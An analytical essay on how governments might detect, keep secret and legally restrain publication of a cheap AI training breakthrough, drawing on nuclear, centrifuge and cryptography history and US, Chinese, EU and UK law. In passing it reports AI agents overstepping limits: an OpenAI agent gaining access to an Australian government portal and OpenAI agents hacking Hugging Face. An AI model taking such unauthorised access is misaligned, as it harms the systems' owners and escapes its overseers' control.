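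His inference worked because nuclear physicists had until recently published nearly everything. Leading AI companies now publish little about how they train their models, so governments would learn almost nothing from their silence. A university group that suddenly stopped posting papers would be a better clue, but this usually happens because a company has hired its members.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and the United States detected the test from its fallout. On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. Scientists analysed the dust, and President Truman announced the finding on 23 September. A CIA memorandum dated 20 September, when other officials already had the evidence, still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most likely one.

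The US Air Force had been responsible for detecting foreign nuclear tests only since 1947, and without its monitoring programme the United States might have learned of the 1949 Soviet test much later. The programme detected radioactive debris that the Soviet Union could not contain, but training an AI model leaves no such debris. The closest equivalent would be signs that a finished model was already in use, such as unusually capable cyberattacks or a sudden run of inventions from one laboratory.

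DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, is the most recent example and the closest to a breakthrough that needs little compute. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. Arnold quotes a report in *The Cipher Brief*, a national security publication, that senior policymakers from the Biden and Trump administrations, and many leading developers, said they were surprised. The report inferred that American intelligence agencies had not given a warning.

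Much of the shock came from a training cost of about $5.6 million, which DeepSeek had published in December for DeepSeek-V3, the model on which it built R1. The figure was the price of renting chips for the final run at $2 an hour, and DeepSeek stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers in total. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend in costs. DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000.

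Arnold uses R1 as evidence that governments should watch algorithms as closely as chips. R1 supports him on the failure to warn, but it is weaker evidence of a hidden breakthrough, because V3's method and cost were public for weeks before markets reacted. Many people then mistook the price of one training run for the cost of the whole effort. With a real breakthrough, governments could also overlook a published paper and then misjudge the size of the saving.

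### How long disclosure takes

A case from 2026 gives a rough idea of how quickly a government hears from a cooperative company. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Depending on the exact dates, the government heard 72 to 101 days after the event and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out.

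A 72-hour reporting rule could have removed most of the delay after OpenAI found out, but it would not have shortened the delay before that, which was at least a month. Legal deadlines start when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has happened, and how long discovery takes depends on the company's own monitoring.

A 32-chip training run would take 90 days, so a government that heard about it as slowly as Australia did, counting from the start of the run, would find out at about the time the model was finished. If the delay began only once the model was finished, others would have more than two months to copy it or train their own before the government knew. A company would also have stronger reasons to hide a valuable discovery than an embarrassing accident, although its staff would recognise the discovery sooner than they noticed the agent.

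### Missed breakthroughs and false alarms

Arnold's article criticises Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that states should deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its projects. The threat works only if each state can tell what the other is doing, and Arnold thinks states would often misjudge this.

In his example of a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is close to superintelligence, when China is preparing a national cloud service. In his example of a false negative, American spies miss a powerful new model design and China reaches superintelligence first. He argues that chips and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, that a breakthrough could come faster than analysts can confirm it, and that AI work spread across many sites would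 strain intelligence agencies' resources. Governments might also spread false information to hide how advanced they are.

He wrote about superintelligence in general, and most of his examples concern large projects. A breakthrough that needed little compute would make false negatives much more likely, because governments would get no warning from tracking chips. It would also strengthen his point that spying on a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing its work. A satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't help anyone build an AI system, but an agent who learned enough to confirm that a low-compute method worked might well have learned the method too, and the developer would have every reason to treat that agent as a thief.

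More sensitive monitoring would miss fewer breakthroughs but raise more false alarms, and when breakthroughs are rare, false alarms soon outnumber real ones. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of a breakthrough that makes powerful AI cheap to train, and that an intelligence service would raise the alarm in 90% of years with a breakthrough and 5% of years without one. In 1,000 such years, there would be ten breakthroughs and nine correct alarms. The other 990 years would produce about 50 false alarms, so roughly 85% of all alarms would be false.

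These numbers are made up, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Chance of a breakthrough in a year | Share of alarms that are false, if 5% of quiet years produce one | Share of alarms that are false, if 1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 52% |
| 5% | 51% | 17% |

Watching individual groups would be worse. If the service monitored 1,000 laboratories and had a 5% chance each year of wrongly suspecting each one, it would raise about 50 false alarms a year. If the chance of a breakthrough were 1% a year, it would raise a correct alarm about once in 111 years.

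A second warning helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. In the original example, if another equally accurate source also raised the alarm, the chance that the breakthrough was real would rise from 15% to 77%. But sources often aren't independent. A whistleblower, a journalist and a foreign spy service might all be repeating one rumour, or one company's claim about its training costs.

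A 15% chance of a real breakthrough would justify interviewing researchers, testing a company's models or bringing in outside experts, but it is a poor basis for attacking another country's laboratories. Arnold fears that a state would act on such weak evidence anyway, because it could lose everything by failing to stop a rival. If a government had the method, from a published paper or an informant, it could try it. With training a thousand times cheaper, this would cost almost nothing and take up to three months, and smaller runs might give an answer sooner. If the method remained inside a rival's secret programme, the government would have to judge the alarm by the strength of its sources.

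## How long can a technical idea be kept secret?

Once a government knows about a breakthrough, how long it has to act depends on how soon others obtain the same method. Important technical secrets of the last century lasted from about five weeks to about 14 years. Secrets at AI companies have mostly lasted months.

### How secrets end

A secret can end because someone who knows it passes it on or a spy steals it. Other researchers may also discover it independently or work it out by studying what the discoverer has built.

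Tighter security reduces leaks and theft, and keeping a product off the market prevents rivals from studying it. Neither stops other people from having the same idea, though the holder can slow them down by hiding that the idea works.

Knowing that something is possible speeds up rediscovery because it makes the search worth paying for. Suppose a laboratory could test an unusual way to train AI for $10 million, and success would be worth $300 million. If its researchers think the approach has a 2% chance of working, the expected return is $6 million, which is less than the test costs. If a rival's success raises that estimate to 20%, the expected return is $60 million. Researchers who know that an answer exists also keep going after early failures that would otherwise make them stop.

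After August 1945 everyone knew that atomic bombs worked. That autumn William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how. They opposed scientific secrecy, and they published what they found (*A tale of openness and secrecy*, Physics Today).

### Earlier secrets

| Secret | Secret from | Others had it by | Interval | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
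| Number of neutrons that a splitting uranium atom releases | March 1939 | April 1939 | About 5 weeks | A French team measured it and published |
| Carbon's suitability for nuclear reactors | Spring 1940 | 1945 | About 5 years | The US government described its reactors after the war |
| Improved gas centrifuges | 1960–61 | 1974–75 | About 14 years | A. Q. Khan stole designs |
| Public-key encryption, the idea | 1969 | 1976 | About 7 years | American researchers had the same idea |
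| Public-key encryption, the RSA method | November 1973 | 1977 | About 3.5 years | American researchers found the same method |
| Design of an implosion bomb | 1940s | 1967 | 2.5 years of work | Newcomers designed one from open sources |

In early 1939 physicists had just learned that uranium atoms can split, and wanted to know whether each split releases enough neutrons to cause more splits in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared a German bomb. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes what followed. Joliot's team and a Columbia University group that included Szilard and Enrico Fermi found, within weeks of each other, that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Fermi thought secrecy was wrong, but the Columbia group agreed to delay its papers.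 Leading physicists in Britain and a rival laboratory in Washington promised to cooperate.

Joliot refused to withhold his results. He doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group had proposed. If others published first, he might lose the funding he needed to develop nuclear power. An inaccurate American news report had also led his team to believe that the main result was already public. On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both countries started official research programmes. Companies that agreed to withhold an AI method would face the same problem, since a single developer who expected the others to publish could end the arrangement by publishing first.

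Secrecy worked better after the war began. In spring 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used to build a reactor, and Columbia persuaded Fermi to keep the figure secret. German scientists made their own measurement later that year, got it wrong, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. The American secret lasted partly because the Germans thought they already had the answer. AI researchers who tried a cheap training method on a small scale and saw no benefit might also wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

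Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks American physicists had censored their whole field without government involvement. This was slightly too late to stop two Berkeley scientists from publishing the first step towards making plutonium, which they did on 15 June 1940 because they hadn't noticed its connection with fission. The lack of papers after that was also the clue that Flyorov noticed in 1942.

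Gas centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the form used in bombs. In February 1960 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Control of and Cooperation in Gas Centrifuge Research and Development Technology* warned that as many as 20 to 30 foreign countries might soon be able to build a production plant. The United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to classify the work. The commission's chairman doubted that secrecy would succeed but thought it "worth trying," according to Burr's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (2015). News of the talks soon leaked, and a front-page *New York Times* story that October made the technology better known.

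The arrangement still lasted until the mid-1970s, when Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor, stole centrifuge designs. In late 1966 only 495 Americans had clearance for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for the older enrichment process and more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons. Khan's associates also had to buy specialised equipment through secret networks, and Pakistan did not make weapons-grade uranium until about the early 1980s. Someone who stole an AI training method that needs little compute might need only 90 days on rented chips to use it.

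Public-key encryption lets people send each other secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. James Ellis, who worked at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had the idea in 1969, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a simple way to do it in November 1973, according to *Non-secret encryption*. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found another method in 1974. GCHQ classified all of it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two Americans who knew nothing of this work, published the idea in 1976 with a method much like Williamson's, and three researchers at MIT found Cocks's method a year later.

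GCHQ disclosed its work only in 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. It therefore kept its files secret for 28 years but had the idea to itself for about seven. The Americans solved the problem without a leak, a product to study, or any hint that somebody had already solved it.

In the 1960s the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment to test how hard it would be for another country to design a nuclear bomb. It hired three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and asked them to design one using only unclassified information. They finished in 1967, after about two and a half years, and the laboratory's experts apparently judged their implosion design credible. Their task was easier because they knew that such bombs worked, had two decades of published physics to read, and did not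 have to make plutonium or build the device.

### Rediscovery and unwritten skill

The American sociologist Robert Merton thought that independent rediscovery was normal in science. *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) describes his study with Elinor Barber of 264 discoveries that two or more people had made separately. He argued that once a field has the necessary knowledge and enough people are working on the same problem, several of them will reach the answer, so losing any one of them makes little difference. He also thought that many discoveries that seem to have been made by one person would have been made by others too, if those others hadn't dropped their work when they saw the result in print.

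A list of multiple discoveries can't show how common they are. It also gives little evidence of how long a second discoverer would have taken if the first had kept the idea secret. GCHQ kept its discovery secret, so its case is more useful for estimating lead time than most of Merton's examples.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that nuclear weapons are slow to copy because designing them takes tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. They point out that most later nuclear powers took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though they knew a bomb was possible and some had stolen information. They also suggest that the skill could fade if designers stopped practising it. Shortages of uranium and plutonium slowed the later nuclear powers too,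 so missing skill does not explain all of the delay.

AI methods vary in how much unwritten skill they need. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research organisation RAND based on consultations with 20 experts in AI and security, found that some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, while others, including the central mechanism of the Transformer, are small enough to leak in a casual conversation. It found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect.

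Merton's account would fit better if the breakthrough were a short program. Stolen code would run the same way on the thief's chips as on the inventor's, whereas someone who stole a drawing of a centrifuge would still have to build one that worked. Much of the unwritten skill in AI today is in keeping thousands of chips working together, and a 32-chip run needs little of it. Copiers would still have to choose settings and notice when a run was going wrong, but at about $140,000 an attempt they could afford to learn from failed runs.

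MacKenzie and Spinardi's account would fit better if only the main idea leaked, or if the method depended on dozens of small adjustments that its inventors never wrote down. Even then, rivals could hire someone with the skill. Gernot Zippe worked on centrifuges in the Soviet Union after the Second World War and left in 1956 without notes. He rebuilt the Soviet machine at the University of Virginia because, he recalled, "I had it in my head" (Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*).

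### Secrets at AI companies

Reasoning models show how quickly rivals can copy an important method. Reports of an OpenAI project called Q* appeared in November 2023, and the company released the resulting model, o1, in September 2024. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (Shlegeris, 2026) counts this as ten months of secrecy. DeepSeek's R1, an open model that matched o1 on many tests, came out a little over four months after o1 and 14 months after the first reports of Q*.

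The release of o1 probably helped DeepSeek develop its own reasoning model. Anyone could see that o1 took longer to answer and did better as a result, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. A cheaper way to train an ordinary-looking model would be harder to infer, because users would see the same answers whatever the training had cost. The method might still leave traces in the model's weights, but the owner could keep the weights private and sell access to the model.

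How soon rivals catch up also depends on what counts as catching up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but that the open models of summer 2026 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a broader measure. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index of general ability, up from three months in its October 2025 estimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for cyber skills. Developers may tune their models to well-known tests, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Faults in the services that host open models may exaggerate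 this difference.

These figures measure the lag between models, which can differ from the lag between their developers' ideas. Developers of open models have less compute and worse data, so they may know the leaders' methods and still produce weaker systems. But many train on the outputs of closed models, and Shlegeris warns that this can make their methods look more advanced than they are. The figures also count from a closed model's release, so they leave out any time the company used it privately. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it.

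Shlegeris, who works on AI safety outside the large companies, guesses that joining one would be about as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He thinks companies have few important technical secrets. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew how best to split compute between model size and training data before DeepMind published the answer in its 2022 "Chinchilla" paper. Shlegeris's estimate probably understates what a distant competitor lacks, because he is well connected and is considering only information useful for safety. He also expects the gap to grow if one company pulls far ahead and no longer needs to release its best models.

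Some researchers at the companies expect this too. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer thought companies would keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. Interviewees also mentioned pressures towards openness, such as the need for revenue, staff who leak milestones, and a culture of boasting.

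Little is publicly known about the theft of AI methods, partly because a company still has an idea after someone copies it and may never notice. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI had told its employees but not the public. Several companies have since accused departing staff of taking secrets to competitors, and xAI has sued OpenAI over poached employees. Shlegeris says researchers sometimes tell him things, unprompted, that sound like important company secrets.

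The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even weak attackers could exploit careless or disloyal staff. Their report sets out five levels of protection for a secret training recipe. At the lowest level, an attacker with one employee's password could read the whole recipe. At the highest, staff work on the recipe only in isolated buildings, and other teams receive only summaries that a security officer has checked. Working this way would slow companies' research and might require government help. At present, a thief also needs compute, data and engineers to use a stolen recipe, but a method that needs little compute would remove much of that obstacle.

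### Estimating the lead

In a simple model, leaks, rediscovery and inference from the product each have a constant monthly chance of revealing the secret, independent of the others. If their average waiting times are L, R and I, the secret lasts 1/(1/L + 1/R + 1/I) on average.

Suppose the method would take an average of two years to leak, and rivals would take an average of three years to rediscover it. If the company kept the model private, so that outsiders couldn't infer the method from it, the secret would last 14 months on average. If the company sold access and outsiders needed an average of eight months to infer the method, the secret would last only five months on average. For a private model, security that doubled the average time to a leak would extend the 14 months to 21. Perfect security would extend it only to 36 months, because rivals could still rediscover the method. The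 secret could also get out much sooner or later than average. Even with a private model and an average of 14 months, there is almost a one in five chance that it would be out within three months.

The waiting times are guesses, but they give results similar to what happened with o1. A rival who learned the method would then need about three months to train a system of its own. The history and the open-model figures together suggest these ranges for the time until the first rival has one:

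| How the discoverer handles the method | Likely lead time |
|---|---|
| Publishes the paper and code | 3–6 months |
| Sells access to the model | 4–8 months after release |
| A company uses the model only internally | 1–2 years |
| A state programme restricts it to a small cleared team | 1–5 years |

Governments could reasonably plan for a discovery at a leading AI company to stay secret for six months to two years. This range assumes that the method offers a thousandfold saving, so that a rival needs about 32 chips, and that people who already build language models could find or understand it. If the method needed thousands of chips, fewer groups could test their guesses and the lead would probably be longer. A method from a neglected field might also take longer to rediscover, as public-key encryption did, because few people would be looking for it.

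Secrets may last longer than the historical cases suggest, because those cases exclude any that never came out. But far more people work on AI now than worked on cryptography in 1970, and many of them change employers. The discoverer may also have told colleagues or investors about the method before realising how much it mattered.

The ranges cover the time until the first rival succeeds, and that rival would have its own reasons to keep the method secret. Khan's organisation did not supply centrifuge equipment to Iran until the 1980s, at least five years after his theft. Wide access could therefore come much later than the first copy, unless someone published the method.

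AI systems could shorten all of these times. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of AI research within several years. A rival with many chips could then use thousands of copies of such a system to search for the method as soon as the rival heard it existed, and the three-year estimate for rediscovery would be far too long.

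## What legal powers do states have over ideas and the firms that hold them?

If a company found a cheap way to train powerful AI and wanted to publish it, its government could keep the country's lead only by stopping publication. Several US laws restrict technical information, but Congress wrote them for nuclear weapons, patents and exports, and none clearly allows officials to stop a private company from publishing an AI training method. The Chinese government has much broader powers.

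### "Born secret" information

The strongest American secrecy law, the Atomic Energy Act, restricts all information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, and about making or using their fuel, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment someone has the idea, even if they have never worked for the government. Anyone who discloses it with reason to believe it will harm the United States or help another country can go to prison for up to ten years, and the government can ask a court to block the disclosure in advance.

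An AI training method isn't nuclear information, so the Atomic Energy Act wouldn't apply. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but it would have to define which information is secret. A law covering every efficient training method would restrict much of the field's ordinary research, while a narrow law would have to describe a discovery that nobody has made yet.

Under the executive order on classification that President Obama signed in 2009, US officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. That would cover a discovery at a defence laboratory and probably one made under a government contract, but not a method that a company found with its own money. The government could buy control of the method if the company agreed to sell.

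### Patent secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private inventions. If the head of an interested agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must order secrecy, according to a Federal Register (2025) notice. The patent office then withholds the patent, and the inventor may not reveal the invention until the agency withdraws the order. Orders last a year, but agencies usually renew them. An inventor who violates an order can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years.

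The Federation of American Scientists (2017) counted 5,784 secrecy orders in force at the end of the 2017 fiscal year. Of the 132 new ones that year, 39 were "John Doe" orders, which apply to private inventors whose work the government has no property interest in. A less reliable source, the video *Your patent sucks*, gives a more recent total of 6,543, with 18 John Doe orders issued in fiscal 2025. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports that only about 50 of the 600,000 applications the patent office receives each year result in a secrecy order.

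The Act affects only people who apply for a patent, so it would not cover a company that kept its method as a trade secret or posted it online. But a company that wanted patents abroad would normally have to file before publishing, because most countries refuse to patent an invention that is already public. Its application would give the government a chance to step in.

### Export controls on knowledge

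The US Export Administration Regulations cover information as well as goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, lists controlled items and decides which countries they may go to without a licence. The rules define "technology" as the information required to develop, produce or use such items.

US export controls can apply even when nothing leaves the country. Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. US permanent residents and refugees are exempt. If BIS controlled a training method for export to China, a laboratory in California would need a licence to show the code to a Chinese researcher on a work visa, even one who had helped write it.

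The rules exclude published information, such as a method that anyone can download from a website, and the results of basic research that a university intends to publish. BIS could forbid a company to email an unpublished method to a laboratory in Beijing, but it would lose control of the method once the company posted it publicly. It is less clear whether BIS could forbid the posting itself, since the method would be unpublished until then.

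### The rule on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of closed AI models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to the export control list. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open ones, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with parts of it, and BIS officials had instructions not to enforce it (Thompson Hine (2025)). But Commerce hadn't formally repealed the rule, and a year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that it was still on the books. The office also found that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress,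 according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS finally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights, in a new regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026 (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). The new regulation concentrates on chips and remote access to them.

The old rule would have done little about a breakthrough that let developers train powerful models with far less compute. It controlled finished models rather than the methods for making them, and its threshold, like those in the reporting laws, would have missed models trained this way. Developers could also escape the control by releasing the weights publicly, because the rule exempted open models.

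### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The ban applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The government feared that users could get round the safeguards that stopped the models from helping with cyberattacks.

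Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. Two weeks later, Commerce exempted some trusted partners. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the requirement, it withdrew it altogether (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)).

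The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds, a law allowing interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither had supported a worldwide ban before. BIS had also told companies for years that using software over the internet wasn't an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or code, so the company has released no technology. A customer sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce gave way.

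That objection would not help a company that wanted to share a training method, because sending someone the code does hand over the technology. The company would instead rely on the exclusion for published information and on the constitutional right to free speech.

### Emergency powers and takeovers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to make companies put government orders first, and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The government can also use it to demand information, as President Biden did in 2023 when he required AI developers to report very large training runs. A president might use the Act to obtain the details of a new method from a company or to give the military priority access to its services, but the Act contains no general power to stop the company from disclosing the method.

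Most of the Defense Production Act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an eight-month extension, from 30 January to 30 September 2026. In August the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included a further extension in its draft stopgap spending bill.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who declares an emergency block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. But Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which arguably include a scientific paper and its code.

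A president who wanted to take over the company would need authorisation from Congress. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no authority to do so. If Congress authorised a seizure, the government would have to pay the owners fair compensation. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes the bill as a response to rogue models, but switching off a model would not stop people from using a published method to train another.

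### Can a court stop publication?

American courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraint, or blocking speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers 6–3. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.

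The government came closest to meeting that test in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance, had worked out the main principles of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article. The government argued that the article contained born-secret information and asked a federal court to block publication.

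Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary order on 9 March and a longer injunction on 26 March. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, though he accepted that it wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, since a bomb would also need rare materials and a large industrial effort. He decided that the possible harm of nuclear war outweighed the magazine's rights. He also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly allowed such injunctions. In September, while the magazine was appealing, a Madison newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November.

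*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* concerned an encryption program that Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written and wanted to publish with a paper explaining it. Officials told him in 1992 that he would need an export licence of the kind required for weapons. He sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for him 2–1. The judges held that source code could be protected speech because programmers use it to express ideas to one another. They found the licensing system unconstitutional because officials could refuse permission without clear standards, a firm deadline or prompt review by a court. The court then withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules in early 2000 and the rehearing never took place.

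Neither case therefore binds a judge today. No appeals court decided whether the government can restrain an idea that a private citizen developed independently, and the only judge who allowed such a restraint relied on a statute written for that purpose. *Bernstein* concerned a licensing system covering many people, and its reasoning may not apply to a single injunction granted after a hearing. It also concerned code that people can read. Only a computer can use model weights, so their protection is more doubtful.

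Congress could try to avoid the speech problem by banning the research itself. A law against running certain experiments would regulate conduct, as existing laws on dangerous pathogens do, and courts would probably accept it more readily than a ban on papers. The methods Scher considers for verifying such bans under a treaty include reviewing papers before publication. In the United States, that review would have to avoid the faults judges found in Bernstein's case. Scher also guesses that criminal penalties would cut work on frontier AI to 1–10% of its earlier level, but his estimate is for today's compute-heavy research. If a method needed only 32 chips, even 1% of a field of tens of thousands of researchers might be enough to spread it.

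### China

Chinese officials have more ways to control a discovery and far fewer legal obstacles. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, lets officials classify information about science and technology. The commerce and science ministries also keep a list of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. In August 2020 they added personalised recommendation algorithms to that list, while ByteDance was under American pressure to sell TikTok's US business. The change meant ByteDance would probably need Beijing's permission to include its algorithm in a sale.

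The Chinese government also directs companies less formally. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, many private companies have Communist Party committees, and state investors hold small stakes with special rights in subsidiaries of some large technology firms. A company that objected to an order could not ask a court to strike down the underlying law as unconstitutional.

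These powers work only if officials act in time. Leading Chinese AI companies often publish their methods, and Beijing can't recall a paper that foreign laboratories have already downloaded. A start-up might also publish before anyone in government understood what it had found.

### The European Union and Britain

A discovery in Paris or Berlin would fall mainly under national law, because EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The EU's common export rules, set out in a 2021 regulation, cover controlled technology sent abroad electronically but exclude basic scientific research and information in the public domain. Article 9 lets a member state control items not on the EU list for reasons of public security, as the Netherlands has done with chipmaking machines. The EU has no general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule, so a researcher in a German laboratory could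 usually show a method to a foreign colleague in the same building.

Germany's criminal code comes closer to the American idea of born-secret information. It defines a state secret by its content, as something known only to a limited group that must be kept from foreign powers to prevent serious harm to the country's external security. No official has to classify it first, so a private company's discovery might qualify. Prosecutors would still have to convince a court that an AI method met the definition.

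Britain can forbid publication of a patent application under the Patents Act 1977. Its Export Control Act 2002 prevents ministers from restricting scientific communication or the publication of information, unless the restriction is necessary and goes no further than it has to. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 is more useful because it lets ministers block someone from acquiring sensitive assets, including ideas and techniques. In 2022 they used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, but free publication is hard to describe as an acquisition. Ministers could also make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, including regulations to requisition property. These lapse after 30 days unless ministers renew them, and a court could overturn them.

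British judges are more willing than American ones to grant injunctions against publication, and the European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions that are lawful and necessary for national security. But a company publishing its own invention owes the government no duty of confidence. Injunctions also fail once the information is public. In 1988 the House of Lords refused to keep barring British newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir, because the book was already on sale abroad.

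### A company plans to publish on Friday

Suppose US officials learn on Monday that a company in San Francisco will post its method on Friday. They have several options:

| Measure | Who acts | Possible by Friday? | Would it stop publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to delay | White House or Commerce | Yes | If the company agrees |
| "Is informed" letter | Commerce | Yes | Unclear, but it would restrict sharing with foreign nationals |
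| Patent secrecy order | Commissioner for Patents, at an agency's request | Only if the company has applied for a patent | Yes |
| Defense Production Act order | President | Perhaps | No, but it could force the company to inform the government |
| Temporary restraining order | Federal judge, at the Justice Department's request | Yes | Yes, for up to 14 days at first |

Officials would probably begin by asking the company to wait before sharing the method. In June 2026 another AI developer agreed to a government request to release its new models first to a small group of partners. A company that expected huge profits from the method might welcome a reason to wait, though one committed to open science might not.

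If the company refused to delay its paper, the Commerce Department could send it an export-control letter within days. Commerce would want an assessment of the danger, and its export-control chief told Congress that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does that work (S&P Global). The company could argue that the letter didn't cover material it was about to make public. But a wilful breach of export law can bring 20 years in prison, and few company lawyers would advise posting the paper before a judge had ruled, so even a legally weak letter might delay publication.

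The Justice Department could also go to the federal court in San Francisco by Thursday. A judge can grant a temporary order without hearing from the company if the harm would happen before the company could be heard. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for up to another 14 days without the company's consent. Judges granted temporary orders in both the Pentagon Papers and *Progressive* cases, and one would probably do so here, because publication can't be undone and a mistaken delay would last only a few weeks.

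The company would have a much better chance at the full hearing. The government would have no law like the Atomic Energy Act to rely on and would have to show that publication would cause direct and immediate harm. The company would reply that any harm would depend on what other people later built, and that the method might also bring great benefits. If the company had tried the method only on small models, a full test would take about 90 days, far longer than two temporary orders could last.

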